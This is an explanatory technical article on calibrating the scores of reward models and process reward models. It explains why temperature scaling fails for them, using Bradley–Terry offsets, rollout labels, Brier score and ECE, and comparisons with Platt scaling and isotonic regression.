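# Why temperature scaling fails to calibrate reward models and verifiers

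## Reward scores, calibration and temperature scaling

A reward model scores the output of another model, usually a large language model. Developers use the scores in training, to reinforce high-scoring outputs, and at inference, to select the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. Many reward models give scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right if the scores are calibrated, which means that for every score s, a fraction s of the answers given that score are right.

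Neural-network classifiers often fail this test because they are overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. It works well on many image and document classifiers but has done poorly on models that score reasoning step by step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found it inadequate for these models, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) again reports scores that overstate the chance of success. Part of the difficulty is deciding, before any fix is applied, which event's probability the score is supposed to represent.

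### Reward models and verifiers

The generator, also called the policy, is the language model whose output the reward model scores. A verifier is a reward model whose score should indicate whether an answer or a step is correct.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to output the probability that a solution to a grade-school maths question is correct. For each training question, they sampled 100 solutions from a separate generator model and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning was marked right. For a new question, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times bigger.

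An outcome reward model scores only the complete solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a PRM on about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 model-written solutions, that people had labeled positive, negative or neutral. The PRM learned to predict the label after each step. Using its scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a representative subset of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The PRM beat the paper's outcome reward model at every number of samples tested.

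A PRM returns one score per step, so comparing whole solutions requires a rule for combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the lowest step score instead.

### How scores pick answers

Cobbe and colleagues used the selection rule now known as best-of-N, which samples N complete answers, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search applies the scores earlier, while the solutions are still being written. The program holds K prefixes, each made up of the question and the reasoning steps so far. The generator writes M alternative next steps for each prefix, the PRM scores all K × M extended prefixes, and the program keeps the top K. This repeats until the solutions are complete. With K = 8 and M = 8, a setting Park and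 colleagues used, the PRM scores 64 candidates each round and the program discards 56. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that beam search does better on harder questions and with small sampling budgets, while best-of-N does better on easier questions and with large budgets.

Both procedures depend only on the order of the scores they compare. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for three answers lead to the same choice as scores of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.03. If the generator is weak and the questions are hard, the lower scores may be close to the true probabilities of being correct and the higher ones far too high, but best-of-N would return the same answer with the same accuracy. To serve as probabilities, scores must also match observed frequencies.

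There is a small exception when a PRM's step scores are recalibrated and then multiplied to rank solutions. Recalibration preserves the order of the individual scores, but not necessarily the order of their products. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.7 and 0.7, and another has 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.49 and 0.45, so the first solution ranks higher. A correction that moves scores toward one half might turn 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.7 into 0.604, while leaving 0.5 unchanged. The steps keep their order, but the products become 0.365 and 0.375, so the second solution now ranks higher. The same problem affects voting schemes that add up the scores of all solutions sharing a final answer, which Wang and colleagues also tried, but not ranking by the lowest step score.

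### Three events a score might describe

The event might be that a judge prefers this answer to another one. Many general-purpose reward models are trained on pairs of answers in which someone marked the better one. The difference between two scores then helps predict which answer a judge would prefer. A single score can't be interpreted this way, and the preferred answer can still be wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the resulting error for Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Converting its raw score r to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−r</sup>) gave 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47.

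The event might instead be that the current step is correct, which is what labellers judged for Lightman and colleagues. A step's correctness can differ from that of the solution's final answer. In their data, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions reached a correct answer. That gap is wider than usual because the researchers deliberately chose convincing wrong solutions for labelling. In a small first phase, where labellers rated several alternatives for each next step and continued from a good one, 58.6% of steps were correct and 85.1% of solutions reached a correct answer.

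Finally, the event might be that the generator will get there in the end. Park and colleagues define the success probability of a prefix as

$$p = \Pr(\text{the generator reaches a correct final answer} \mid \text{question, steps so far}).$$

A correct first step on a very hard problem can have a success probability near zero, and a mistake that the generator usually corrects later can leave that probability high. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a "value model", which predicts how the solution will end. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many PRMs are trained on labels that record how solutions ended.

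Success probability depends on both the prefix and the generator. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the generator in its symbol for this probability. Before any step exists, the success probability is the chance that one sampled answer is right. On the same 500 questions from MATH (the MATH500 subset), Park and colleagues measured an average of 23% for Llama-3.2-1B and 80% for Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary PRM takes the question and the steps as input, but not which generator will continue, so it must give the same text the same score for both generators.

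### Estimating success probability with rollouts

We can't observe a success probability directly, so the standard approach is to estimate it with Monte Carlo rollouts. The generator continues from the same prefix several times independently, and the estimate is the fraction of continuations that end in the correct answer. If 6 of 8 do, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75.

Eight rollouts give a rough estimate of a prefix's success probability. When the true probability is 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. A prefix with a true probability of 0.05 will show no successes in eight tries about two times in three. More rollouts would help, but they take a lot of compute. Park and colleagues sampled 8 solutions for each of 500 questions and ran 8 rollouts from every prefix of every solution. With ten steps per solution, that is 320,000 continuations for one generator.

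Rollouts also supply training labels without the cost of human labellers. Wang and colleagues describe a soft label, which is the share of continuations that are correct, and a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation is correct and 0 otherwise. A step with 6 correct continuations out of 8 therefore gets the same hard label as a step with 1 out of 8. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience.

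### Measuring calibration

Suppose a PRM scores ten prefixes, five at 0.9 and five at 0.4, and rollouts give an estimated success probability for each prefix.

| Score | Estimated success probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.3 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, or here between prediction and estimated success probability:

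$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \tilde p_i)^2 .$$

The Brier score for the ten prefixes is 0.110. Park and colleagues also report the positive Brier score, which counts only overestimation by setting the difference to zero for any prefix whose score is too low. Here it is 0.095, so most of the squared error comes from scores that are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares averages. One sorts the predictions into bins, for instance ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between the average prediction and the average success rate in each bin, and weights each gap by the share of cases in the bin:

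$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score in } b - \text{average success in } b\,\bigr| .$$

In the example the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, each with weight one half, and the ECE is 0.15.

If we replace the PRM with a program that always answers 0.5, the average success rate of the ten prefixes, the ECE drops to zero, because all predictions fall into one bin and their average equals the average success rate. But the program gives a nearly finished solution the same score as a hopeless one, and its Brier score is 0.125, worse than the miscalibrated PRM's. Park and colleagues warn about this collapse to a constant score, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* concludes from it that ECE alone is not enough to choose between methods.

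The Brier score does not normally reach zero, even for a perfect forecaster. A forecaster who knew the true success probability p in every case would still differ from an eight-rollout estimate by p(1 − p)/8 in mean square, which is up to 0.031. Against single right-or-wrong outcomes, the minimum is p(1 − p), up to 0.25. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparisons on the same cases are much more useful. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) argue for such comparisons in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of calibration methods. A correction that works on the scores alone cannot improve how well they separate good cases from bad, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. If the correction destroys useful distinctions, the Brier score includes that loss too.

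### Four post-hoc corrections

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a correction to its scores on a separate calibration set. For a process reward model (PRM), that set pairs scores with rollout estimates. Two of the four standard methods work on the logit, or log-odds. A typical PRM has two raw outputs, one for "good" and one for "bad", and its logit is their difference, z = ℓ<sub>good</sub> − ℓ<sub>bad</sub>. The uncorrected score is σ(z).

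Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number T:

$$q = \sigma(z/T).$$

To fit temperature scaling, one computes the logits on the calibration set, finds the T that minimizes cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers), and uses that T for every future score. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, which makes the search easy. Park and colleagues describe choosing T by a calibration metric such as the Brier score instead. Temperature scaling raises the odds of each score to the power 1/T. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so T = 2 makes them 3 to 1 and the score becomes 0.75. A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5 and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it, but the order of the scores stays the same and no score crosses 0.5.

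The same formula is used in text generation, where users set the temperature T by hand to make a language model's output more or less random. In calibration, T is fitted to data. Mattei and Loureiro trace this use to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox. The method became popular in deep learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that it often beat more elaborate ones on image and text classifiers.

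Platt scaling, which is older in machine learning, fits a slope and an offset:

$$q = \sigma(a z + b).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T, b = 0. The offset b shifts all logits by the same amount, so it can move a score across 0.5.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing map from old scores to new ones that has the smallest squared error on the calibration set, without assuming a formula for the map. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and, wherever the success rate falls as the score rises, pools the neighbouring cases and gives them their average success rate. For example, if four equally large groups have success rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, in order of increasing score, their new scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

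Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. A higher bin does not necessarily have a higher value.

Applied to the ten prefixes, with cross-entropy as the criterion for temperature and Platt scaling, the methods give these results:

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.4 becomes | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
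| Temperature scaling (T = 2.2) | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling (a = 0.65, b = −0.58) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Histogram binning (ten bins) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |

This example makes Platt scaling look better than it would on a real calibration set, because its two parameters can always fit two distinct scores and a real set has far more. Temperature scaling raises the lower score, 0.4, although it was already too high, because any T large enough to bring 0.9 down also brings 0.4 up. None of the corrections gets the Brier score below 0.085. Apart from rollout noise, the remaining error comes from variation among prefixes with the same score. The five prefixes scored 0.9 have success rates between 0.25 and 1, but any function of the score alone has to give all five the same number.

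## What the training objectives say about the meaning of a score

Researchers often say that reward models are poorly calibrated because they were built for ranking, which is a fair explanation for models that learn from comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, describes the scores of these models as relative and uncalibrated, which makes it hard to choose a score above which to accept an answer. Most process reward models (PRMs), however, learn from a different loss (the quantity that training minimizes), so the explanation is mostly wrong for them.

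### Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero

General-purpose reward models usually learn from an annotator's choices between two answers to the same prompt, the question or instruction that the generator received. The reward model gives each answer a reward, which can be any real number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer:

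$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e<sup>r₁</sup> gives the second form. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

averaged over all pairs, where r<sub>w</sub> is the reward of the preferred answer and r<sub>l</sub> that of the other. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the reward difference as the logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality.

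Now add a constant c(x) to every reward for the prompt x. The constant cancels:

$$\bigl(r_w + c(x)\bigr) - \bigl(r_l + c(x)\bigr) = r_w - r_l .$$

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss. The constant can also differ between prompts. For example, adding 5 to all the rewards for one question and subtracting 3 from all the rewards for the next would leave the loss unchanged.

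| Rewards for two answers | Difference | Preference probability | Sigmoid of each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.50 |
| 7 and 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.999 and 0.993 |

The loss treats these two pairs identically. But applying the sigmoid to single rewards would imply that the worse answer in the first pair has a 50% chance of being right and that the worse answer in the second is almost certainly right. A trained network does have some offset for each prompt, but it comes from the network's starting weights, its architecture and what it learned from other prompts. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cannot correct this offset.

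People who work with these models adjust for the offset by hand. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) shifted each preference model's scores to the same average before comparing the models' accuracy on high-scoring answers. When they tested for gender bias, they compared score differences between paired words because the scores themselves are "not directly meaningful".

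*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, addresses the offset during training. One of its methods trains several small reward models on top of the same language model and uses the spread of their rewards as the uncertainty. If one model gives two answers the rewards 2 and 0 and another gives them 7 and 5, both imply the same preference, yet the rewards for the first answer have a standard deviation of 3.5. The method therefore adds a penalty on (r<sub>w</sub> + r<sub>l</sub>)², which pulls the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero. If the difference stays at 2, both pairs become 1 and −1. This replaces the arbitrary offset with a convention. The sigmoids of the rewards are now 0.73 and 0.27, and they would be the same whether both answers were right or both were wrong.

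Information about absolute quality has to come from labels other than comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. With comparisons alone, its loss pushes the preferred answer toward the top of the scale and the other toward the bottom, even if both are good. The paper therefore adds labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad.

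### A temperature on the reward difference

For predicting preferences, the offset does no harm, because it cancels before the temperature comes in:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{T}\right).$$

Suppose annotators choose the first answer in only 73% of pairs with a reward difference of 2, where the model predicts σ(2) = 0.88. Dividing the difference by a temperature of 2 changes the prediction to σ(1) = 0.73, whether the rewards are 2 and 0 or 7 and 5.

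Temperature scaling even has an advantage over Platt scaling here. The two answers' probabilities of winning must add up to 1, so a reward difference of zero has to give each answer a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling guarantees this, whereas a Platt offset of b = 0.5 would give each of two answers with equal rewards a 62% chance of beating the other.

This loss tends to produce errors of scale. Once a model orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a number above 1 lowers the loss, because −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove the same for two related losses that use graded preferences. When they trained without a penalty on large values, the rewards kept growing on both training and held-out data. A temperature above 1 shrinks the inflated differences between rewards.

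*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) applies this correction by fitting a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs. It then measures cross-entropy and squared error on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. This makes the comparison between models fairer, since a model no longer looks worse merely because its rewards are on the wrong scale.

Some preference models need little correction. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by score difference and checked how often the model's choice matched the human one. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated without temperature scaling, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The researchers expected the calibration to hold only for answers similar to the training data, and they found that scores became less reliable as reinforcement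 learning pushed them higher.

More recently, *RewardUQ* trained models on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on the separate benchmark RewardBench. For two base models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four of its methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, but the paper had already screened its settings for an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. It also counts every pair in both orders, which is sensible for preferences but gives a perfect ECE to a model that always predicts 0.5. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and their predictions further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

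The Bradley–Terry formula extends to more than two answers: the probability that answer i is the best is e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup> over all candidates j. A constant added to every score for a prompt still cancels. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, applied this formula to reward models on RewardBench2, where each question has four candidate answers. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small slip can make an entire answer wrong in these categories, so confidence is less closely related to correctness. If so, good calibration on general preferences is a poor guide to how well a model will verify maths.

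Even a well-calibrated preference model predicts only which reply annotators would choose. Bai and colleagues describe a test pair about US presidential elections in which one reply admits not knowing the answer and the other gives a detailed explanation with subtle errors. Their models scored the second reply much higher, although the honest reply was the test's correct choice. This was an unusually hard case because the researchers had written both replies, and the models had seen only model-written answers in training.

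### What a PRM learns from step labels

A typical PRM learns from one labelled step at a time. In the standard setup that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, follow, the model predicts "Yes" or "No" after each step, and the score s is the probability of "Yes". If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the loss is cross-entropy:

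$$L = -y \log s - (1-y)\log(1-s).$$

If a PRM cannot distinguish between the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score s. When a fraction q of the steps have the label 1, their average loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = q, where the loss is lowest. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. For example, if 70% of the labels are 1, a score of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, while an overconfident score of 0.9 gives 0.76.

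This loss therefore rewards calibration directly. It also leaves no free offset, because adding a constant to every logit changes every score and so changes the loss. A PRM trained this way learns to estimate a probability, not just to rank, though limited training data can still leave it overconfident, as with any neural classifier. It estimates the probability of the label, which may not be the event that a user of the score has in mind.

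Human step labels train a PRM to predict the chance that a labeller would call a step good. In the data that Lightman and colleagues collected, most steps were correct but most solutions were not, so a PRM could match these labels perfectly and still be a poor predictor of whether a solution would end correctly.

Soft rollout labels come closest to success probability. Each label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and it can replace y in the loss above. A single label is noisy, but on average it equals the success probability, so the best score is still that probability. This probability applies only to the generator that wrote the continuations.

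Hard rollout labels change the target much more. When the success probability is p, at least one of N continuations is correct, which makes the hard label 1, with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

| Success probability | Average soft label | Chance of a positive hard label, 8 rollouts | Chance of a positive hard label, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
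| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |

More rollouts make soft labels more precise but push hard labels further from the success probability. With 16 rollouts, a PRM that fits its hard labels perfectly gives a score of 0.56 to a prefix from which the generator succeeds 5% of the time. No temperature can lower that score to 0.05, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5.

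Solving the formula for p would undo the distortion in principle, but it would work badly for high scores. With 16 rollouts, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a success probability of 0.25 and a score of 0.999 to 0.35, so an error of 0.009 in the score changes the estimated probability by ten percentage points.

Li and colleagues used VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which contains 565,096 solutions to visual reasoning problems, with 3.17 million steps and 16 continuations from each step. The hard label is positive for 96.4% of the steps, but the continuations succeed only 85.7% of the time on average. A PRM that reproduced the hard labels perfectly would therefore overestimate success by about 11 percentage points on its training data.

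Li and colleagues also trained PRMs on subsets that each contained a quarter of this dataset. For one subset, they selected the solutions with the lowest average success rates. For another, they favoured solutions that mix good and bad steps.

| Training data | Steps with a positive hard label | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 96.4% | 85.7% |
| Random quarter | 96.4% | 85.9% |
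| Quarter with the lowest success rates | 87.4% | 60.1% |
| Quarter favouring mixed solutions | 89.0% | 71.6% |

In the quarter with the lowest success rates, the gap between label and success rate grows to 27 points. The generator often reached the answer by luck or by correcting an earlier mistake, and Li and colleagues argue that positive labels from such rare successes act like wrong labels and harm training. Of the three quarters, the mixed one produced the best PRM on a benchmark with human step labels, followed by the one with the lowest success rates and then the random one. The benchmark's F1 score measures how well a model sorts steps into right and wrong. It doesn't measure calibration, so the best training data for finding errors may not be the best for estimating probabilities. Selecting different solutions also changes how common positive labels are, and training with cross-entropy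 shifts the scores in the same direction.

### PRMs that learn to rank steps

Some PRMs do learn from comparisons, such as the process preference model in rStar-Math, a system for mathematical reasoning. Others learn to rank steps by their Q-values, a reinforcement learning term that here means expected success. The ranking explanation is more convincing for these models.

Suppose the loss compares two possible next steps after the same prefix. After one prefix, the generator succeeds 4% of the time with the better step and 2% with the worse one. After another, it succeeds 98% and 96% of the time. The better step wins both comparisons, and the model could give either pair the rewards 2 and 0, or 7 and 5, with the same loss. The constant that the loss leaves undetermined can therefore differ between prefixes of the same prompt, not only between prompts.

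A loss that only compares steps after the same prefix leaves a free constant for each prefix, which can cause problems even for search. This constant does not affect the choice between two next steps after one prefix, because both rewards contain it. But beam search compares candidates that extend different prefixes, and their rewards may contain different constants. A loss that compares all steps within a question would put these candidates on a common scale. It would still leave one free constant per question, so the scores could guide the search but could not be used to predict which questions are likely to end in a correct answer.

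### From a good ranking to probabilities

There is a serious argument that ranking and probability are much more closely related than the usual explanation suggests. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) recommend training a model to rank and then applying isotonic regression. They measure ranking by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They prove that the score of a calibrated model with the best possible AUC equals the true probability in every case.

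The proof relies on the fact that the best possible ranker's score always rises when the true probability rises. Each score therefore corresponds to exactly one probability, which isotonic regression finds even if the original scores had no meaning as probabilities.

Menon and colleagues tested a ranking loss followed by isotonic regression on three real datasets, using linear models. On GCAT (23,149 examples), logistic regression had a mean squared error of 0.0579. Adding isotonic regression lowered it to 0.0423, and replacing the logistic loss with the ranking loss lowered it only slightly further, to 0.0419. On hospital records, the ranking method was no better than plain logistic regression (0.0460 against 0.0458). When the task was to choose whom to ask for a donation, it raised profit on the test set from $13,338 to $13,671. So the ranking loss did not prevent good probability estimates,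 but it did not help much either.

Their result needs a good ranking of all cases together. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the order of answers to the same prompt, which is a much weaker condition. Consider two questions with two kinds of answer each, all equally common, and two reward models:

| Answer | True chance of being correct | Reward from model A | Reward from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
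| Hard question, better answer | 0.30 | 2 | 7 |
| Hard question, worse answer | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| Easy question, better answer | 0.95 | 7 | 2 |
| Easy question, worse answer | 0.70 | 5 | 0 |

Both models have the same Bradley–Terry loss, and both pick the better answer to each question. With enough calibration data, isotonic regression turns model A's rewards into exactly the right probabilities. In model B, the success rates in order of increasing reward are 0.70, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.30, so isotonic regression pools all four and gives every answer 0.5. A benchmark that only compares answers to the same question can't distinguish the two models.

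Real reward models are probably not as bad as model B. Bai and colleagues scored replies from a few thousand separate conversations and found that replies labeled "harmful" had significantly lower scores than the others. Each score was for a different prompt, so the offsets had not hidden the difference. Isotonic regression can use whatever order exists across prompts. But the training loss does not guarantee that order, so anyone relying on it has to test it on many different prompts.

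PRMs that learn from step labels are easier to calibrate, because cross-entropy puts all questions on one scale. The argument of Menon and colleagues largely applies to these models, and the remaining obstacle is the quality of the ranking. The proof requires that cases with the same score have the same true probability, which was not true of the ten prefixes in the earlier example. Menon and colleagues also warn that isotonic regression can overfit where data are sparse. If the highest score in the calibration set belongs to a single success, the method assigns a probability of 1 to every future case with that score or higher.

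### Learning the scale during training or afterwards

If the loss shapes what a score means, it might be better to build the desired scale into training than to correct the scores later. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this for preference strength using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate each pair of answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

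Their method uses six thresholds to divide the possible reward differences into seven intervals, one for each level. If the thresholds were ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, for example, a difference of 2 would fall in the interval for level +2. The model gives a probability for every level, and training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together. In the best-performing version, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones. The same symmetry is why temperature scaling of a reward difference needs no offset.

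For comparison, the researchers trained three reward models with modified Bradley–Terry losses. One loss weights each pair by preference strength, one requires a larger margin for stronger preferences, and one converts strengths into soft labels such as 0.95 or 0.65. They then froze each model and fitted the six thresholds. The error in the table is the average distance between the predicted and actual levels.

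| Loss | Thresholds | Error on 8,677 training pairs | Error on 448 test pairs | Exact level on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Fitted afterwards | 1.320 | 2.667 | 10.9% |
| Margin | Fitted afterwards | 0.994 | 2.181 | 16.1% |
| Soft label | Fitted afterwards | 1.609 | 1.725 | 12.9% |
| Ordinal | Learned jointly | 0.443 | 1.060 | 29.7% |

Joint training did much better, but the experiment doesn't quite support Afsharrad and colleagues' conclusion that fitting thresholds afterwards cannot replace it. They fitted the later thresholds to the pairs used to train the reward models, where reward differences are likely to be larger than on new pairs. Post-hoc calibration normally uses separate data for this reason. Two of the three errors roughly doubled on the test set, and two of the three models named the exact level less often than the 14.3% expected from guessing uniformly among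 seven levels. The comparison also changes both the loss and when the thresholds are fitted, and it uses only one training run per method. A fairer test would fit thresholds on held-out pairs, including for the jointly trained model's rewards.

The paper also reports that joint training makes mistakes less severe. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average reward difference of 3.83, while the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.50. The ordinal model ranks better because it makes fewer errors, but their smaller average size is harder to interpret, because the two models may use different scales and the ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps thresholds and rewards small. Dividing the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would also reduce its average to 0.50 without correcting any of the 433 errors.

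Joint training also leaves the offset undetermined. The thresholds apply to reward differences, so rewards of 2 and 0 still predict the same strength of preference as rewards of 7 and 5, and neither pair shows whether either answer is correct.

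## What one temperature can and cannot correct

Whether temperature scaling works for a process reward model (PRM) depends on the kind of error in its scores. Most PRMs learn from cross-entropy, as ordinary classifiers do, so there is reason to expect the method to work for them too. An invented example with a single score shows most of the difficulty.

Suppose a PRM gives every prefix a score of 0.9. For a quarter of the prefixes the generator's success probability really is 0.9, and for the other three quarters it is 0.1, so the average is 0.3. The mean squared difference between the score and the true success probability is

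$$0.25\,(0.9-0.9)^2 + 0.75\,(0.9-0.1)^2 = 0.48 .$$

The best temperature lowers this error to 0.16, and replacing 0.9 with the best single value lowers it to 0.12. Only a method that distinguishes the two groups reduces it to zero.

### No score crosses 0.5

Let c(s) be the average success probability of all prefixes with score s. Temperature scaling is exactly right if one number T satisfies

$$\log\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)} = \frac{z}{T}$$

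for every score s, where z is the logit of s. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use artificial data that meet this condition. Each case has a number u between −1 and 1, the model's score is σ(Au), and the true probability is σ(κu). With A = 4 and κ = 2, the highest score is 0.98 where the true probability is 0.88, and T = 2 corrects that score and all the others. David Cox, whom Mattei and Loureiro quote, described errors of this kind as probabilities that "vary too much".

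A single temperature cannot correct scores that are all too high. Dividing a logit by a positive T never changes its sign, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no other score crosses it. If the true success rate at some score above 0.5 is 0.1, the corrected score will still be more than 0.4 too high.

In the example, T = 10 lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.55. The score approaches 0.5 as T grows without limit, and there the squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, in both groups. Fitting with cross-entropy has the same limit. The loss falls from 1.64 toward log 2, about 0.69, as T rises, while a score of 0.3 would give 0.61. A search program would therefore return the largest T it allows. If 1/T could be negative, the best value would be −0.39, which would turn 0.9 into 0.3 but also turn 0.1 into 0.7, reversing the ranking.

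Real calibration sets contain many different scores, which all have to share one T. Setting the derivative of the cross-entropy to zero gives the condition that the fitted temperature satisfies:

$$\sum_i z_i\,(q_i - y_i) = 0,$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the corrected score and y<sub>i</sub> the outcome or the estimated success probability. The errors cancel when weighted by their logits, but they need not cancel without the weights. For the ten prefixes in the earlier example, T = 2.2 gives corrected scores of 0.73 and 0.45. Their average is 0.59, although the average success rate is 0.5.

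Platt scaling's offset adds the missing condition, Σ(q<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>) = 0, so the average corrected score on the calibration set equals the average success rate. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls this property global balance. It is weaker than calibration, which requires the success rate to match the corrected score at every score value.

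The fixed point at 0.5 is part of what makes temperature scaling attractive for classifiers. A classifier's hard prediction is the class with the highest probability, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes it. With K classes, a linear correction multiplies the vector of raw outputs by a matrix W and adds a vector b. If the largest output has to stay the largest for every possible input, then

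$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^{\top}, \qquad b = \gamma \mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. The terms with α and γ add the same amount to every class, so they disappear when the outputs become probabilities. Only β, which is 1/T, remains. With two classes the result is easy to check, because Platt scaling crosses 0.5 at z = −b/a and therefore changes some hard predictions unless b = 0.

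Temperature scaling keeps each score on the same side of 0.5, which makes sense for a classifier whose hard predictions are usually right. A process reward model's hard prediction is that a step is good or bad, and the generator may have only a 10% chance of success even after a good step. If the score is supposed to mean success probability, there is no reason to keep it on the same side of 0.5. The theorem is then a reason not to use temperature scaling, since any linear correction that moves a score across 0.5 must be something other than temperature scaling.

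Very easy calibration sets cause the opposite failure. Mattei and Loureiro show that if all labels are 0 or 1 and every hard prediction is right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every score toward 0 or 1. This can happen just because the set is small. They mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy.

### Temperature scaling when classes overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves a related limit for classifiers with many classes. In the simplest version of its setting, classes come in pairs that partly overlap, and an input in the overlap belongs to each class of the pair with probability one half. The classifiers fit every training example with high confidence, and their outputs change little close to a training example, so in the overlap they confidently predict whichever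 class a nearby training example happened to have.

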